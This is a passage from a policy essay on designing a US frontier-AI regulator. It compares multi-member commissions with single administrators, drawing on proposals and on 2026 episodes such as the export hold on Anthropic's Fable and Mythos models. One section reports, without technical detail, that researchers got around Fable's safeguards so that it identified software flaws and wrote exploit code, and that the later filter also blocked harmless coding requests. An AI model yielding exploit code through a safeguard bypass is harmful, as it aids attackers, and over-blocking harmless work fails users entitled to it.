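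The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to act against a dangerous system. The department would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Consultation brings in other views before a decision, but all the officials involved serve the same president, so the public is unlikely to hear of any disagreement.

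### Sunstein's commission

Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has made the most explicit case for a commission. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) proposes a five-member agency with a chair. Sunstein argues that having several members would make the agency's leadership more deliberative and bring more perspectives to it.

In principle he would also protect them from political pressure, though he notes counterarguments. After *Slaughter*, he thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that Congress could limit the president's power to fire them. He suggests the president might instead promise publicly to remove members only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, and it wouldn't bind the next president. But it would make firing a member more embarrassing, which might protect one who always loses the vote, though probably not one who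 was blocking something the president wanted.

The commission would write rules, investigate, demand reports from companies and impose civil penalties. It could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably with court review. It might have to report on the risks within 90 days of its creation, in classified and public versions. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models or take its funding from AI companies.

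He calls all this preliminary and doesn't mention a party cap or separate statements. Those omissions matter for his argument about perspectives, because a president could fill all five seats with people who agree.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also called for an agency like the NRC or FERC. An AI regulator that copied either in full would have the party cap and separate statements that Sunstein leaves out, but it would also need a quorum and could have tied votes.

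### A regulator paid for by the industry

The administration's own idea resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that regulates them under the SEC's supervision. In July 2026, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for a similar AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies had complained that the government's recent moves to slow their releases were ad hoc. The plan would give these companies, and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks, a larger role in setting standards. The president had not yet reviewed it, and the body's funding and the SEC's role were undecided.

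Three days before the Bloomberg report, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal for a body run by independent technical experts. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for doing business in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis wanted industry to fund the body because the talent and computing power it needs are expensive. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the idea.

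Industry funding is also its most obvious problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when firms selling securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry. The article warns that even public members can drift toward other interests over time, and recommends that no AI company's money be used to write the standards.

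FINRA has to submit its rule changes to the SEC, so a minority SEC commissioner could, in principle, dissent from an AI standard and publish the reasons. In practice, SEC staff approve many FINRA rules without a commission vote, and the SEC had no Democratic member in late 2026. Its commissioners also know much more about securities than about AI.

Congress could not free the body entirely from government supervision, because courts limit how much public power a private organization may use on its own. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would probably need the same kind of review, and the reviewing official or commission would be under the president's control.

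### President Trump's post and Gadinis's answer

On September 14, 2026, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also wrote that day that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, Solender reports. Both remarks are arguments against regulating AI at all, whether through an under secretary or a five-member commission.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis reads the post as a warning about who would control any agency. He lists three proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency exists, Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, and the Treasury wants its version of FINRA. According to Gadinis, each would ultimately give control to a federal official whom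 the president can fire. He says the Treasury's body would report to a Treasury official, not the SEC. If he is right, the body would have no link to a commission.

His alternative is a private board that writes safety standards, plus auditors who check whether each company meets them. He argues that the labs already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test their models, but lack an independent check. He models this on accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write accounting standards, and for 25 years it was, in his words, a club. The SEC refused to recognize its standards until the committee changed. From 2001 its successor's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 securities regulators gained only a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require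 companies to use the standards.

Gadinis's argument is about independence, but his model also has a strong tradition of dissent. The international accounting board and its American counterpart both publish dissenting members' reasons with the standard they opposed. A member of an AI board based on this model could criticize the majority without fearing the president, which a member of a federal commission no longer can.

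In his own history, though, the accountants' club reformed because the SEC had something it wanted. An AI standards board would need some authority to make its standards binding, and if that authority were a federal agency, the president could stop the agency from recognizing the standards. State laws offer a way around this. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and a state could also require them to meet the board's standards.

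For now, the White House runs federal oversight of frontier models itself. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair, also chairs its Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration was in effect licensing models under an unpublished framework. A dissenter inside that process would have no public decision to dissent from. Any of the bills would improve on this, because federal law generally requires an agency to explain a new rule in public.

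### The European Union's AI Office and AI Board

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which is part of its staff rather than a separate agency. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's 27 members, one from each EU country, decide by majority. But their discussions are confidential and they share responsibility for the result, so an outvoted member doesn't publish a dissent.

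The EU's AI Board has a representative from each member country and mainly gives advice and coordinates national regulators. The AI Act doesn't require it to publish minority views. The law also creates a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to a model they think is dangerous. These alerts go to the model's regulator, whereas an American commissioner's dissent goes to the public.

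### The designs side by side

In the table, "general law" means the ordinary federal requirement to explain a rule when issuing it. The row for Khanna is based on the assumption that Congress would copy the NRC and FERC closely, and the row for Gadinis describes the accounting boards he uses as his model.

| Proposal | Who decides | Appointment and removal | Party balance | Published reasons | Right to dissent |
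|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary (assistant secretary in the November version) | In the July version, the commerce secretary appoints and can fire | None | With rules and threshold reviews | None |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the commerce secretary | President appoints the secretary with Senate consent and can fire at will | None | With rules, under general law | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Same, for the energy secretary | None | With rules, under general law | None |
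| Sunstein's commission | Five members with a chair | President could fire members but might promise not to | Not specified | With rules, under general law | Not specified |
| Khanna's commission | Five members with a chair | President appoints with Senate consent and can probably fire at will | At most three from one party | With rules and orders | By custom |
| Administration's plan | Industry-funded body under the SEC | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
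| Gadinis's standards board | Full-time private experts | A foundation appoints, and regulators can veto | None | With each standard | Yes, printed with the standard |
| EU | European Commission, through the AI Office | Governments nominate, the European Parliament approves, and the Commission's president can demand a resignation | One member per country | With decisions | None in public |

Groups that campaign for AI safety have put little weight on the last column. In September 2026, a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups called these the minimum they would expect of any federal law, and didn't ask for a commission. Public Knowledge, which defends the commission form at other agencies, signed the letter.

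## What a commission would do well and badly in regulating AI

An AI regulator would have several different tasks, and a design that suits one can suit another badly. The table compares a five-member commission with a single administrator on four of these tasks. It assumes that the commission has at least one minority member, which the president could prevent by leaving seats empty.

| Task | Speed | Technical knowledge | Exposure to a few large firms | Public reasons |
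|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a dangerous model within days | Administrator is faster, unless the chair can act first | Equal, since both rely on government testers | Commission is slightly safer, since a firm must persuade a majority | Commission, if a dissenter can see the evidence |
| Licensing auditors | Administrator is faster on routine licenses | Equal | Little difference | Commission, mainly for approvals that nobody would appeal |
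| Writing standards | Little difference, since both must take public comments | Commission, if its members have different backgrounds | Depends on whether the firms want the same thing | Commission |
| Punishing a developer | Administrator is faster | Equal | Little difference | Commission |

### Holding back a model: June 2026

Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls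 on Anthropic*. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an order requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The order followed tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which the national cyber director and the treasury secretary had joined. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

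The government gave the public no reasons that day. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a license to export something. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment, according to Lawfare. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

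The main factual question was whether Fable had given Amazon's researchers anything that other models would not. Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that answer, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter.

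Lutnick pointed to Anthropic's behavior when he eased the controls. On June 26, he let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, citing "significant progress" in addressing risks, according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a Reuters account carried by DW. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. None of this shows whether the original model was dangerous enough to justify the order.

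The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". About 20 companies got access at first. OpenAI described these partners in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) as organizations whose participation it had "shared with the government", which is a weaker claim than saying the government approved them. The government published no decision, so outsiders could not tell which description was right. OpenAI complied but objected to making the process permanent.

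### How a commission might have handled it

Some commissions already have emergency procedures. The SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days, and when the members can't assemble in time, one commissioner can act as duty officer and report to the rest afterwards. The SEC once kept a company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that it could not renew a suspension without new grounds.

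An AI commission could work similarly. The chair could hold back a model immediately, but the hold would lapse after five days unless a majority confirmed it. Suppose the regulator receives ten reports like Amazon's in a year and only one describes a real danger. If it holds back every model for 18 days, the length of the June controls, the nine harmless models lose a total of 162 days on the market. With a five-day limit and members who judge correctly, they lose 45 days, and the dangerous model never returns to the market. If the commission had to vote before acting, the dangerous model would remain available for those five days while members decided.

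Most of the saving comes from the deadline, which Congress could also impose on a single administrator. The vote adds something only if another member examines the evidence differently. In June, a skeptical commissioner could have read Amazon's report and asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to try the same prompts on other models over the weekend. The members might still have confirmed the hold, because officials tend to fear blame for a cyberattack more than for a needless delay. But a dissenting commissioner with no stake in the company would have told the public by June 17 what the comparison found.

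The procedure has two weak points. A 2–2 tie would release the model, however dangerous it was. A chair could also avoid a vote by making a private request, as the White House did to OpenAI, so the law would have to treat such a request as a hold and start the clock. Sunstein would give his proposed commission explicit emergency authority rather than have it rely on the general exception that lets agencies skip public comment for good cause. His reason applies equally to an administrator. Lutnick had to stretch an export law because no statute covered the situation.

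### Licensing auditors

Most AI licensing decisions would be routine, and commissions handle routine work poorly. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC's commissioners left most licensing cases to others. Five commissioners regulating AI would probably delegate most licenses to the staff, who answer to the chair, so the decisions would differ little from those of a single administrator.

Commissioners' votes would matter more at the beginning because hardly any precedent exists, and the first few approvals would settle what counts as a competent audit. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government should check developers itself until a private auditing market develops. States disagree on whether audits should be mandatory. New York and California legislators dropped the requirement from their frontier-model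 laws before passing them, while Illinois kept it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

A dissent is most useful when the regulator approves an auditor it should have refused. A rejected auditor can sue, but nobody has much reason to challenge a lenient approval, because the auditor has its license and the developers have an easy examiner. A minority commissioner could at least publish an objection, much as the FTC's Republican commissioners did over the agency's settlement with Rytr.

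Neither a commission nor an agency with one head would do much about staff who hope to work for the firms they oversee. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, has five members. KPMG, one of the four dominant audit firms, hired several of the board's employees and used confidential lists of audits due for inspection. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges. The leak came from staff rather than the five members, so an agency with one head would have had the same problem. AI could have fewer large auditors than accounting does, at least at first, and most of the people able to test a frontier model already work for the developers.

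### Writing standards

Public comments and the prospect of a lawsuit slow a rule down under either design, as the CFPB's payday rule showed. The harder problem is that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, as the Council on Foreign Relations article on a possible regulator notes. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the best ones score near the maximum, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate for a system that keeps changing soon goes out of date. The article suggests that AI companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering consortium such as MLCommons, while neutral funders pay for the work of deciding what "safe" means.

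That division also suggests where several decision-makers would help. In laboratory games, groups beat individuals at estimating something with a right answer, provided they don't all make the same mistake. An engineer, an economist and a security specialist might make different mistakes. But a standard also requires choices that no test can settle. Some state bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths and others as more than 100, and a commissioner who disagreed with the majority's number could make them defend it in public.

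Developers would try to influence either kind of regulator. CSIS found that the modest state bills, which mirrored what companies already did, became law while the strictest ones failed. A single head may resist better when all the firms want the same thing, as Bergman and Fredén found. The leading developers would probably all oppose expensive tests, but one might welcome a test that a rival would fail. A commission would then hear from competing interests, as FERC did from pipelines and gas utilities. ARI wants the government to have the final word because, by its account, all three top labs have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years.

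### Punishing a developer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a single official can act against a developer within days. The company's contracts prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow "all lawful uses". It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

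Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government that August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to explain. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and it now relied mainly on distrust of a company that had criticized it in the press. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond before the penalty, and that the designation was arbitrary and capricious.

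The dispute over the measures against Anthropic was between a customer and a supplier, and no AI commission would have had a role in it, so it is limited evidence against single administrators. But a commission that wanted to punish a developer would have to vote on a complaint, and a minority member who saw no justification in the record could say so that day. Anthropic waited about four weeks for Judge Lin to block the measures with a preliminary injunction, and six months for her full ruling. A smaller company might have settled, as Rytr did.

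A commission majority can also retaliate against a developer, particularly now that the president can fire its members, and a dissent wouldn't stop the penalty. Courts protect developers whether the regulator is a commission or a single administrator. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision about the SEC, an agency has to go before a jury to seek civil penalties for something like fraud, which removes much of the speed an administrator would otherwise have. A commission's advantage against retaliation is the early public record, and perhaps a chair's reluctance to bring a weak case in front of a hostile colleague.

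### When the evidence is secret

A dissent persuades people by pointing to facts they can check, and an AI regulator will often be unable to publish those facts. A report on how to bypass a model's safeguards, for example, would also teach people how to do it. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that evaluators' findings would be national security secrets, and that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A commission would add to that risk because five commissioners with five aides each would mean 30 people with access to the files.

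The closest test is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress set up to check whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy. Its five members, no more than three from one party, can read classified files. The board can advise and report but can't stop a program. Its regular reports to Congress must include minority views.

In September 2023, the board split 3–2 over Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The collection also picks up Americans' messages with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for them. All five members wanted Congress to renew the program. The three Democrats also wanted a special court to approve searches for Americans' messages. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, dissented from that recommendation, arguing that it would obstruct searches that protected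 the country.

Outsiders could follow much of the argument because the government had released statistics and some examples. But they could not judge the most important question, how often the searches had actually helped, because many of the cases were classified. Readers without a clearance had to decide which members to trust, and it is tempting to do that by party. Legislators with clearances could check more. Congress renewed the program in April 2024 without requiring court approval, but the Biden administration had also opposed that requirement, so the dissenters can't take credit for the result.

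In January 2025, President Trump fired the three Democrats. One of them, chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, had two days left in her term. The other two sued and won in a trial court that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The firings left Williams as the only member, so the board lacked the three-member quorum it needs to issue formal reports. A president risks less politically by firing a critic who works in secret, because voters never learn what she would have objected to.

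AI evidence is less secret than surveillance evidence in one respect. Experts without clearances could dispute the June order because they could try the same kind of task on other models. No outsider could try it on GPT-5.6 before its release. A dissenting insider would therefore add the most on unreleased models, where readers would also be least able to check her claims.

Congress could require an unclassified summary of every dissent, with the full version going to the intelligence committees and, in a lawsuit, to the judge. Someone other than the chair should decide what to remove. In 2019 the FTC cut parts of Commissioner Chopra's dissent without explaining why, which is a reason not to leave redactions to the majority. AI companies would also ask for many redactions to protect trade secrets.

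### Party seats or expert seats

Commissioners at the SEC, the FTC and the FCC have so far mostly voted along party lines on AI rules. But those votes were largely about how far an agency's existing powers reached, which the parties have long disagreed about. Views on the most capable models divide less clearly by party. The main bills on those models have sponsors from both parties. While the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the effort, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley attacked unfettered AI development, as Bracy reports. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

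The surveillance dispute shows how badly party seats can represent views on such a question. On the oversight board, only Democrats had supported court approval for searches about Americans. When the House voted on requiring warrants for those searches, 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats were in favor, and the measure failed on a 212–212 tie. The board's report would have misled readers about which party gave the requirement more support in the House.

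A party cap on an AI commission might therefore produce two minority members who agree with the majority about catastrophic risk but disagree about consumer protection. Congress could instead reserve seats by expertise, for example one each for machine learning, computer security, biology, economics and civil liberties. It has done this on a small scale. One Federal Reserve governor must have experience with community banks, and the EPA's air-quality committee must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state pollution agency.

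Seats reserved for technical experts would raise the level of technical argument but wouldn't guarantee disagreement, because a president can usually find a computer scientist who shares his views. The best-qualified candidates for the machine-learning seat would also tend to come from AI developers, own shares in them, and have jobs there to return to. Rules on selling shares and on later employment would help, but they would shrink the pool of candidates. California gets some independence by splitting the appointments to its privacy board among several officials, including legislative leaders. Congress can't do the same for a federal regulator, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that legislators may not appoint officials who enforce federal law.

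A commission can both limit each party to three members and require expertise. The limit keeps someone on the commission who owes the president no loyalty, and the expertise requirement makes that member more likely to understand the AI models they vote on. But each added condition makes seats harder to fill, and vacancies have already left several commissions without minority members or a quorum.

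### Four design options

*Staff and documents for minority members.* Each commissioner could have a technical aide cleared to see test results, and a right to question the government's evaluators directly. The NRC chair's duty to keep colleagues informed is a precedent, though the Jaczko dispute shows that such a duty can fail without a means of enforcement. The June episode also supports the idea, because the useful question was technical and the deadline was short. But giving more people access would increase the security risk, and the agency may need the few qualified testers more urgently for the testing itself. Congress could limit both problems by letting the commissioners share a small technical office.

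The D.C. Circuit already requires commissions to answer dissents from their final decisions, and agency staff told Jacobs that this duty had increased the exchange of views. Congress could write the duty into an AI statute so that it applied in every circuit and also covered licenses and emergency holds. The commission could impose a hold first and answer the dissent within ten days. The duty would give commissioners a stronger motive to write for judges, as Roniger fears, and a developer with good lawyers would use any unanswered point to get its model released. That danger would be smaller if a court could only order the commission to explain further, and the hold stayed in place meanwhile.

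The chair could have the power to order an emergency hold on a product, with the commission voting on it later. The SEC's short suspensions and the NRC chair's authority in a plant emergency are precedents, and the power would remove the commission's biggest handicap. It would also let one person, whom the president can fire, take a product away from hundreds of millions of users. A ban on renewing the hold without new evidence would guard against the SEC's old practice of repeatedly renewing suspensions. Tied votes need an explicit rule. If a tie ends the hold, a vacancy could put a dangerous model back on the market, and if a tie extends it, two members could keep a competitor's product off the market indefinitely. Sending ties to a judge within a few days would avoid both problems, though few judges have any experience of evaluating AI.

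A single head with an advisory board that can publicly dissent would fit the bills now before Congress, which already rely on one official. The best evidence for this design is the dispute between the EPA and its scientific advisers over the soot limit. The AI board would need clearances, a legal right to publish its disagreements and an administrator obliged to answer them. Its members could be engineers and biologists chosen without regard to party, and since they would decide nothing, Congress would have more freedom to protect them from removal. But they would have no vote to bargain with, and a board that meets a few times a year could not review a hold in five days unless some members were on call. An administrator who picks the members can also replace them, as EPA administrators have done, so someone else, such as the National Academies, would have to choose them.
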